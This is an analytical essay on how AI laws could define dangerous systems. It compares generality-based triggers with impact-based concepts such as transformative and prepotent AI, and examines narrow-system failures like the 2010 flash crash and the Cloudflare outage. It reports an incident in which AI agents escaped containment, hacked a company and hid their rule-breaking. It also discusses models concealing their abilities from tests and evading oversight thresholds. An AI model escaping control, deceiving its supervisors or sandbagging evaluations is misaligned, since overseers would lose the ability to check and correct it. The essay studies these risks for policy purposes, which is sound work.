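### The case for generality as the danger sign

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that breadth matters because the greatest risk comes from systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. He defines autonomy as the ability to pursue goals without continual human direction, generality as the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence as how well it does them.

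The argument is that a system lacking autonomy, generality or high competence leaves part of the job to a person, who can stop. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be far better at it than any chemist, but it only answers questions, and a person decides what to do with the answers. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot can be competent on every subject, but if it only answers questions, people still have to act on what it says. A system with all three properties can take over the whole job, including the parts where someone would have noticed a problem. It can also look for ways its designers never thought of to get around obstacles, and its supervisors may not understand what it is doing.

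Aguirre concludes that society can get most of the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, from powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. He would make the rules stricter for systems that are strong in more of them. A system strong in only one would need no permission to train, and any duties on its release would depend on its intended use. A system strong in all three would need official approval before training began, along with evidence that its developer could keep it under control.

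He also proposes fixed limits on computation above these grades, of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. No one could exceed them without an international agreement to raise them. The training limit is ten times the threshold in the American state laws, which impose duties above that threshold but don't cap training. A computer running at the speed limit would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days. The speed limit would also restrict the computation a model does when it runs, which rules based on training compute don't cover.

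Aguirre's criterion treats the ranking algorithm as more serious than the first part of the Sanders bill does. The algorithm decides what to show without human approval and predicts what people will click on better than a human editor could, so it arguably has two of the three properties. But his grades don't account for reach, so the algorithm would get the same grade if it ranked posts for a club with 200 members. The argument from control is strong when the fear is that humans will be unable to stop a system. It is weaker when people could stop a system at any time but choose not to because it makes money, or when a narrow system could transform the world, as the theory of "prepotent" AI allows.

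In Britain, too, a supporter of a ban has described the danger by its effects. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the supporter warned of AI "capable of seizing control of our critical infrastructure" and running influence operations. A legislator who fears those outcomes could also write a rule about infrastructure and influence operations that applies regardless of how general the system is.

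### Does anything happen on the day AGI arrives?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise that AGI marks a change that policy should respond to. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test was unmistakable, and a country that had the bomb could use it at once. A new AI capability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, customers have learned to trust them, and organisations have changed how they work. In their view, this diffusion takes decades. Very little outside the laboratory would be different on the day it built AGI, however defined, so a government would have no particular reason to act then rather than a year earlier or later.

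They also separate capability from power. A system might be able to run a bank, but it has no power over money until somebody gives it access to the accounts. Safety policy can therefore control that access. This favours rules that are triggered when a company deploys a system or gives it authority, whether the system is narrow or general.

AI's benefits spread slowly, as do harms that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses. Other harms can happen without wide adoption. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A rule triggered by wide adoption would not have covered that exercise, while a capability rule might at least have required stronger containment.

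Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may shorten the delay by speeding up AI research. Laboratories can adopt their own systems immediately, without sales contracts or regulatory approval. If those systems do much of the work of designing their successors, several generations could arrive before hospitals and banks have finished adopting the first. Rep. Whitesides's office gives this as the reason for the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal centre track AI's part in building new AI. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Casar likewise told reporters that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced models without human input.

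The two sides disagree about which part of the process is slow. Suppose a system takes two years to develop and the economy takes twenty to absorb it. Doubling the speed of research would save one year out of 22, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But over those twenty years, laboratories would produce twenty generations of systems instead of ten. A later one might be able to do the work of adoption itself, by writing the software and redesigning the procedures that had held the first one back. Clinical trials and power station construction would be harder to speed up. It is also uncertain whether research would accelerate in proportion, since experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is.

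Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't justify using AGI as the milestone, because a system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the acceleration without being general. A regulator should then track how much of a laboratory's research AI does, and could start years before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

### One model, two scores

A milestone trigger also needs a test that gives a definite answer. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is one of the better-known attempts to measure general problem-solving. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system must work out the rules and the goal.

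In September 2026 the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's flagship model had scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same day. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information, passes on its actions and manages what it can remember. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

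If a law had set the milestone at 80 per cent, Astra would have been legal with the first harness and illegal with the second. Both scores are valid, since the standard harness shows how Astra compares with its rivals under equal conditions and the other shows what it can do with good support. A law about danger should probably use the second score, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model would give it the best software they could find. The early Sanders summary would have allowed this, since it counted systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level, and changing the harness is easy.

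The score would not have settled the matter anyway. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra AGI even with a score of 99.9 per cent, but Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI's president said the model could qualify. Success in unfamiliar games is evidence of general reasoning, but it is weak evidence that a system can negotiate a contract or diagnose an illness, and the bill's first limb concerns "most domains".

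How an agency divides domains is another arbitrary choice. If it lists ten domains and a system beats people in six, the system exceeds them in most domains and the ban applies. If the agency splits each of the other four in two, the system beats people in only six of fourteen and the ban no longer applies. The agency would also have to say which people it means, because a system may be better at law than the average adult but worse than a competent lawyer. TechRadar points out that computers have beaten humans at some specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range becomes unacceptable.

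A statute also cannot rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". According to Common Dreams, President Trump announced in September 2026 that US government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under that usage, the term would apply to spam filters as well as to Astra.

### Tests, access and a body to decide

To enforce a milestone, an agency would first need an agreed set of tests, with the domains, human comparison group and test harness fixed in advance. It would have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. It would also have to allow for systems that misbehave during testing. Axios reports that in the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. A system able to do that might also conceal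 its abilities, and under a ban its developer would have a reason to prefer a low score.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would create some of these mechanisms without a ban. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it provides for standardised and classified tests, third-party assessments and blind evaluations, and developers that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. The text on congress.wiki directs the bill's programme to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and to propose responses that might include nationalisation. Developers' duties would apply while officials were still investigating whether superintelligence was possible. This seems more workable than using such an uncertain concept to define a crime.

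Access before release is necessary but comes too late for some risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while a company was still using them in its own exercise. Sanders and Casar would have their department monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". In practice, its inspectors would need to test unfinished versions during training and see how the company was using them internally. They would also need the authority to stop a training run, because if they found superintelligence only after the run had ended, the department would be left to supervise the system's destruction.

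The decision should come from a body that neither sells the model nor competes with it. The Sanders bill gives it to the department, advised by an expert board. The department would face heavy pressure either way, because a positive finding could wipe out a multibillion-dollar investment and a false negative could cause irreversible harm. It would need to publish its reasons and its margin of error, so that a company could challenge the finding and other scientists could check it.

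All of this depends on the agency knowing where the systems are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Aguirre's plan includes approval before training, licences, kill-switches and a registry of chip locations, but the paper's tables list no measure in it for finding hidden computers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous capabilities come to need less computation. Satellites can reliably spot facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also note that the research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites and located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it could trace 15.7 million chips to an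 owner.

On these figures, a high limit is easier to enforce than a low one as long as detection depends on a site's size. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would need about eight years to reach Aguirre's training limit of 10^27 FLOP but only about a month to reach the 10^25 in the Sanders pause. A hidden site of that size is therefore little threat to the higher limit, but enforcing the lower one would depend on chip records, informants and inspections.

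## AI that could transform the world without being general

A law that applies only to AGI rests on the assumption that a system must be general to change the world on a grand scale. Some writers on AI risk drop that assumption and define the systems that worry them by the effects those systems would have on society or the planet, without specifying how many subjects the systems would be good at.

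### From intelligence to effects

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea of "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was about to make AI risk a priority. The term roughly means AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stresses how extreme such a change would be, because other people call much smaller things transformative.

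Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, as of 2016, without help and at about the same cost as people.
- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

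An AI would need broad abilities to do most jobs, but it could take either of the other two routes with a few great strengths. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that speeds up one very important area of science while remaining limited elsewhere.

A legislator could not simply copy this into a statute. Historians would have to judge whether a technology drove a new industrial revolution, and they might not be able to do so until decades after its release. The jobs test could be applied sooner because it concerns what a system can do, but it is also the closest of the three to a test for AGI.

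Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels of transformative AI. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change mainly one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would affect most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would alter the basic measures of human progress and well-being, which they think only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Karnofsky's rough definition corresponds to this highest level.

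Nuclear weapons have very few uses, yet they permanently changed how great powers deal with each other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI surveillance or swarms of armed drones might have a similar effect without any further technical advance. They define each level of transformation by a technology's potential because nobody can be certain beforehand how large its effects will be. They add that a radical transformation might happen without a smaller one first to serve as a warning.

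### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, add the question of whether people could stop the change. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that satisfies two clauses:

- **At least as impactful as humanity.** The effects would be "at least as significant as humanity's transformation of the Earth thus far", including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
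- **Unstoppable to humanity.** After deployment, "no concurrently existing collective of humans would have the ability to reverse or stop" the transformation, even if everyone in that collective suddenly agreed that it should end. Merely altering the nature of the impact does not count as stopping it.

The impact clause roughly matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people could not stop. The unstoppability clause sets politics aside, since a system meets it only if people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. A system that people could switch off but leave running because it makes money is not prepotent, however much damage it does.

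| Concept | What defines it | Must it be general? | Must it be unstoppable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Matches people across most cognitive tasks | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence | Far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field | Yes | No, though it might well be |
| Transformative AI | Changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | No | No |
| Prepotent AI | Changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people cannot stop the change | No | Yes |

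AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do compared with people. Prepotence also depends on the rest of the world, so a system can become prepotent after release without any change to its software. Critch and Krueger describe a conflict between humans that destroys resources or coordination, leaving humanity unable to control or survive a system it could previously handle. A test of the software would give the same result before and after that conflict.

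Prepotent AI would not necessarily cause human extinction, but Critch and Krueger argue that it probably would unless people made a serious effort to prevent it. Their reason is that humans need a particular range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would probably kill anyone who landed on it. The comparison is too pessimistic for a system whose designers want to keep people alive, and Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much care developers take.

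### Fewer skills than a superintelligence

Critch and Krueger quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. They agree that such a system could plausibly threaten human survival, but see no reason why a system would need every ability in the definition to do so. They look for "minimum viable existential risks", their term for smaller sets of abilities that might be enough.

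They give three examples. A system might do independent research better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. It might manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources. Or it might copy itself and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene.

The first two examples would require broad capabilities. A system that surpassed every scientist and engineer would count as general under many definitions, and one that manipulated nations would need to understand language, politics and people. These examples show that a dangerous system need not be superintelligent, but they are weak evidence that a narrow one could be prepotent.

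Fast replication is a better example. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that destroys a large animal by taking its cells apart to make more virus. The virus can do this without being cleverer than the animal in any ordinary sense, because it only has to get past the immune system, which they call a "domain-specific problem". The analogy is imperfect, though, because a virus finds the machinery it needs to reproduce inside its host's cells. Software would need chips and electricity to run more copies of itself, and at present people make and control both.

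Even so, an accurate test for AGI would not flag a system like this, and officials would then have no legal reason to investigate further.

### When the developers don't notice

Critch and Krueger also consider developers who release a prepotent system without realising that it is prepotent. The system may be harmless at first and become prepotent later. Its developers may miss the change because they have stopped following how people use the system, or because they have the information but don't see what it implies. Alternatively, the system may already be prepotent at release, but nobody has checked, or the check gave the wrong answer.

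A safety test can let dangerous systems through without any deliberate deception. Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a system, ten of them dangerous, and discards every version that fails the test. If the test catches eight of the ten, the 92 remaining versions include the two whose dangers it could not detect. Critch and Krueger point out that such selection can favour systems that obscure their abilities, whether or not it makes sense to say that the systems intend to. A system that can plan might also hide its abilities because doing so furthers its assigned goal.

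This mistake affects every other precaution, because a team that believes its software can disrupt only one factory will prepare only for that factory to fail. Critch and Krueger therefore think that a system with unrecognised prepotence is relatively likely to be one that humanity could not survive, and they call for a rigorous theory of how to recognise prepotence.

An AGI trigger makes this kind of mistake more likely. The law doesn't apply to an obviously narrow product, so its developers have no duty to ask what would happen if the whole world used it. A system can also become prepotent after release, so a regulator would need to check it before release and again as it gained new users, equipment or authority.

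### A hypothetical industrial planner

A hypothetical AI system plans mining, energy and manufacturing across several continents. Its owners have told it to maximise industrial output. It decides which mines to open, where to build power stations and what each factory should make. It sends some orders straight to automated equipment and others to managers who have stopped questioning them. It cannot hold a conversation, write code or do anything else outside its job.

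No AI system runs central economic planning today, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention that "decision-making engines" could take it over, with results that might be very good or very bad.

The planner would fail any test for AGI. Whether it meets the impact clause depends on what it changes. If it ran existing industry without expanding it, it would add little to what people had already done to the Earth. If it instead raised output by 15 per cent a year, output would double about every five years, and the total over 20 years would equal about 118 years of production at the starting rate. With growth of 3 per cent a year, the total would equal about 28 years of production at that rate.

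If mining, land use and waste grew in step with output, the faster planner could plausibly transform the Earth as much as all earlier human activity has. Greater efficiency would reduce the effect. The planner must also be the cause of the growth. If managers using spreadsheets would have expanded industry just as quickly, the change would not be a result of deploying AI. Critch and Krueger do not define exactly what it means for an AI system to "bring about" an outcome, and a regulator would have to settle that before attributing a polluted river to the planner.

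The unstoppability clause seems much harder for the planner to meet. People could cut its power, and the miners could go home.

### Could people simply switch it off?

The main objection to the idea of narrow prepotent AI is that a system would need broad competence to resist being stopped. People trying to stop it would disconnect cables, change passwords, send in soldiers and try something else when those measures failed. To resist them, the system would have to foresee their plans, deceive them, break into their computers and defend its own supplies. A system that could do all this would be close to general, so the unstoppability clause would require generality.

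In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives another reason to doubt that a narrow system would resist being shut down. He argues that a system built for a bounded task, such as translating a document, need not have any goal that calls for preserving itself or acquiring resources, however intelligent it is. This argument applies less clearly to the planner, because its instruction to maximise output has no end date and Drexler links self-preserving behaviour to such open-ended goals. But even if the planner's calculations favoured staying switched on, it would have no means of preventing a shutdown.

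This objection conflates stopping the machine with stopping its impact, and Critch and Krueger's clause concerns the impact. People might switch off the planner and still be unable to halt what it had started. This could happen without any strategy on the planner's part if people depend on it, or if it acts too quickly or spreads too widely.

#### Dependence

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as irreversible if undoing it would cause extreme harm. They observe that trying to eliminate electricity now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade rely on it. The same could become true of removing the planner if cities needed its deliveries and nobody remembered how to schedule them by hand.

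Critch and Krueger's clause is stricter because it concerns whether people can stop the impact. A society that could shut down the planner, but only by causing terrible harm, can still stop it, at least on a literal reading. Their definition sets no level of harm, such as millions of deaths, above which people count as unable to stop it. Dependence alone therefore probably doesn't make the planner prepotent, although it could easily keep people from ever switching it off.

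#### Speed

In a 1960 passage that Critch and Krueger quote, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could shut it down, but he might be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

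The same reasoning can be written as a rule. People act too late if:

damage when they notice + (damage per year × years needed to stop) > point of no return

Suppose the planner's waste builds up in the sea, and that beyond 100 units the damage continues by itself. People notice the waste at 30 units, the planner adds 20 a year, and a safe shutdown takes two years. The total reaches 70, so they stop it in time. If dependence on the planner stretches the shutdown to four years, the total reaches 110. It also reaches 110 if the shutdown still takes two years but the planner adds 40 units a year.

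On the strictest reading, a united humanity could cut the power the same day and accept the deaths that followed, which would hold the damage at 30 units. The planner would then be prepotent only if people did not notice the damage until it had passed 100 units, they could not repair it by other means, and the change was large enough to meet the impact clause. Oceanographers would have to determine whether the sea has such a point of no return, because testing the planner's intelligence would not help to answer that.

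#### Spread

People could still stop the planner after it had been copied onto thousands of computers if they could visit each one and unplug it. To be unstoppable, it would, like the virus, have to produce new copies faster than people could destroy them, and that would require automated mines, power stations, chip factories and repair crews.

Critch and Krueger describe a similar scenario in which autonomous corporations begin in fields such as finance and manufacturing, later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and finally sustain and expand an economy without human workers. People would gradually lose the influence that comes from having something to trade. Such an economy might well meet the unstoppability clause, but it would combine many systems with very broad joint abilities rather than being a single narrow system.

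The objection holds for a planner that relies on human workers and whose effects people notice in time, but not for one whose damage is already self-sustaining when people discover it. Real societies are also never unanimous, so a regulator would be unwise to wait for strict prepotence. It could instead estimate how long people would take to notice that a system was doing serious harm and how long they would then need to stop it, neither of which depends on how general the system is.

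### General only in combination

Drexler, who wrote his report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how general ability could come from many systems that each provide a limited service. One might translate, another might design aircraft parts, and others would coordinate the rest. The range of services could keep growing because developing new ones would itself be a service. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" takes the place of "general" in AGI.

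Drexler presents specialized AI services as a safer route to advanced AI than building one all-purpose agent. A translation service might have superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but use it only to translate. If he is right, the harder problem is how people choose to use such services. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he later judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although large language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. That difference matters for regulation because a language model puts many skills into one product, which officials can test directly.

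In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry more about combinations of AI systems. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI on its own. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, and then it assembles the results. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

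They expect this partly for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialist models and software to direct work between them. Shared technical standards already help agents find and use each other's skills. The group's abilities might grow slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinating program. People could also fill some gaps, for instance by doing physical jobs for agents that set the goals.

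A test applied to single models would miss all of this. Suppose 20 specialist agents each master two of the 40 subjects in a test of general ability. Each agent scores 5 per cent, but the group could score 100 per cent with a program that sends every question to the right specialist. If each agent took 10^24 FLOP to train, each would be at a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25, and the group would be at twice the threshold. But the rule applies to each model separately, and each of these models is too narrow to be covered anyway.

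A dangerous system may also have no single company responsible for all of it. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group deploys a system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Either group could have tested its own product honestly and found nothing alarming. Critch and Krueger's definition of an AI system covers this case because it includes any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate.

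Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a hypothesis and propose safeguards, but they report no experiment in which a group of narrow agents becomes general. Combining agents also combines their mistakes. If each step in a task succeeds 90 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the errors, a four-step task succeeds about 66 per cent of the time and a 20-step task only 12 per cent. Single models also appear to be getting broader, judging by GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games, so one of them may reach AGI first. The economic argument still holds, because a specialised system can cost less than a more capable general one.

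To detect a patchwork, a regulator would have to test groups of agents as well as their members. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also points out that verifying each agent's safety does not assure the safety of the whole system. But 20 agents can form more than a million groups, far too many to test in advance. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the groups that actually form. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can solve, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information.

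This monitoring would need records of the traffic between different companies' agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose tamper-proof logs and, for every agent, a registered identity linked to a legal owner. These measures would work inside a controlled marketplace but would miss dealings between agents outside it.

Even with complete records, there might be no clear day on which the group became general, so they recommend following trends alongside any fixed threshold. They also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below known thresholds, and therefore recommend keeping some of the conditions for intervention secret. Inspectors could use a secret condition to decide where to look, but it would make a poor legal trigger because a company has to know when its duties begin.

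## Narrow systems already in wide use: would the triggers have caught them?

The industrial planner is hypothetical, but companies and governments already use narrow systems to trade shares, rank posts, filter web traffic and look for fraud. Some of these systems have failed badly. The argument for regulating them by their impact has four premises:

1. Narrow systems can cause very large harm.
2. Generality-based triggers exclude them.
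3. Other law does not cover them adequately.
4. The excluded systems include some that could cause a catastrophe.

A law that leaves out narrow systems does little damage if other laws deal with them, so anyone who wants new rules must show that the other laws fall short. To justify putting them in an act on catastrophic AI, they must also show that a narrow system could cause a catastrophe. The evidence that narrow systems can cause large harm is much stronger than the evidence that they could cause a catastrophe.

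### How small errors add up

A narrow system can do very large harm even if it makes only one kind of mistake, and each mistake is usually small and correctable. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) describes an example from the Netherlands. The Dutch tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a simple risk-profiling algorithm that used attributes such as dual nationality and income. The algorithm needed little computing power, yet it systematically discriminated against minorities and poor families. Some of the people it wrongly flagged were unjustly pursued for debts, some were separated from their families, and some died by suicide.

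Officials collected those debts, and they could have worked from an equally prejudiced list compiled by hand. But the algorithm applied the same bias to every file it processed, while a prejudiced official can wrong only the families whose files he handles.

Reach therefore matters separately from capability, and a standard formula from statistics shows why. Suppose a system makes N decisions, each of them wrong with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if the decisions are either all right or all wrong together. The expected number of errors is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance of the total, which measures how far it tends to stray from that average, is:

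Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance if errors are unrelated. The brackets add the effect of correlation between each pair of decisions. A million decisions form about 500 billion pairs, so even a weak correlation can add more variance than the first part contributes.

With a million decisions and an error rate of 1 per cent, the system makes 10,000 errors on average. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 100, and the total will nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300. If the correlation between errors, r, is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950.

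Even a correlation of 0.01 could result from occasional days with far more errors than usual. For example, the system might make a million decisions a day. On 99 days out of 100, its error rate is 0.9 per cent, and it makes about 9,000 errors. On the remaining day, a bad update raises the rate to 10.9 per cent, and it makes about 109,000. The long-run average is still 10,000 a day.

If every error does the same harm whenever it happens, correlation between errors doesn't change the average harm. Correlation matters when people can cope with only a limited number of errors at once. An appeals office that could correct 20,000 errors a day would almost never fall behind if the errors were unrelated, but it would leave 89,000 people waiting on the day of the bad update.

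Halving the error rate to 0.5 per cent while r stays at 0.01 lowers the standard deviation to about 7,050, which is still about 70 times the figure for the original system with unrelated errors. Dividing the work among independent systems helps more. If ten such systems each made 100,000 of the decisions, with the original error rate and the same correlation within each system, the standard deviation would fall to about 3,150. Ten companies that bought the same model from one supplier could lose most of this protection. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists the widespread use of similar models and training data as a reason why markets might move together.

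### Two trading failures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary.

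At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought the first of these contracts. They soon began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the program sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The program finished selling in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, working partly by hand and partly with programs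 that took account of price and time.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. But by then trading in individual shares was also disrupted. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to pause when prices moved too far. This was prudent for each firm, but so many paused at once that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from their level at 2:40. The main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down.

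The selling program made a fragile market worse, and the way other programs reacted to falling prices caused much of the remaining damage. Before the pause, the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by long-term investors. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed to bad news from Europe and said its safeguards had worked as designed.

The second failure began inside one company, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code in July 2012 missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and on the eighth server it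 still did. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signalled to the old function that an order was complete, and had never retested the function.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and lost more than $460 million.

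Knight had several chances to prevent this. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders.

Neither the selling program nor the router was AI in the usual modern sense, because programmers wrote their rules instead of training them on data. The two cases are good evidence that a simple program with enough speed and authority can do great harm, but they don't show that machine learning makes such harm more likely.

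### A bot detector that stopped websites loading

Machine learning was involved, though less directly, when thousands of websites and services that relied on Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare carries web traffic and protects its customers' sites against attack. The social network X was among those that failed, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025).

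A Cloudflare product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or an automated program. A file lists which features of a request the model uses. Because attackers keep changing their methods, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which caused the query that built the file to return duplicate entries. The model used about 60 features, and engineers had reserved memory for up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed while loading it. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. Most traffic was flowing again after a little over three hours, and all systems were back to normal after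 nearly six. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the danger, because the model had not misclassified anything. Any file that Cloudflare sent to every machine at once could have caused the same failure. Still, the file changed so often because this kind of detector needs constant updates, and other companies' traffic passed through the detector. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that failures seemed concentrated among services that used the bot detector.

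Sites using an older version of Cloudflare's routing software stayed up, but every visitor received a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block likely bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. One faulty file made the detector useless for all of these sites at once, so the errors were almost perfectly correlated.

### Harm that leaves no log

Trading firms and Cloudflare could reconstruct their failures to the second, but the effects of a social-media recommender system are much harder to establish. Such a system, which may rank posts for a billion people, typically predicts which posts each user will click on, watch or share, and puts those first. It can work as its designers intended and still do harm, for example by favouring posts that make people angry or anxious.

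Suppose that 1 per cent of people develop a certain mental-health problem each year, and that a change to the algorithm raises the rate to 1.01 per cent. Each user's added risk is one in 10,000, which comes to 100,000 additional cases a year among a billion users.

An ordinary study would not detect this. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group, the expected result would be 100 cases in one and 101 in the other, and chance alone would often produce a difference of ten or more. Researchers would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few organisations except the platform itself could run such an experiment.

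The same arithmetic is a reason for critics of the platforms to be cautious. If an effect is too small for outside researchers to measure, they can't rule out that it is zero, or that the algorithm does some good. People who are already angry may seek out angry posts, so a correlation between what users see and how they feel does not show which caused the other. The evidence that recommenders harm people is therefore weaker than the evidence that they reach many people. It supports giving researchers access to platforms' data more clearly than it supports any particular limit on the algorithms.

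### Excluded on purpose

None of the triggers in the AI laws described so far would have covered these systems.

| System | Task | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Selling program, 2010 | Sell futures contracts | None |
| Knight's order router, 2012 | Split and send share orders | None |
| Dutch risk-profiling algorithm | Flag possible benefits fraud | Low, if any |
| Feed-ranking algorithms | Choose the order of posts | Seldom public |
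| Cloudflare's bot detector | Score web requests | Perhaps 6 × 10^16 FLOP on generous assumptions |

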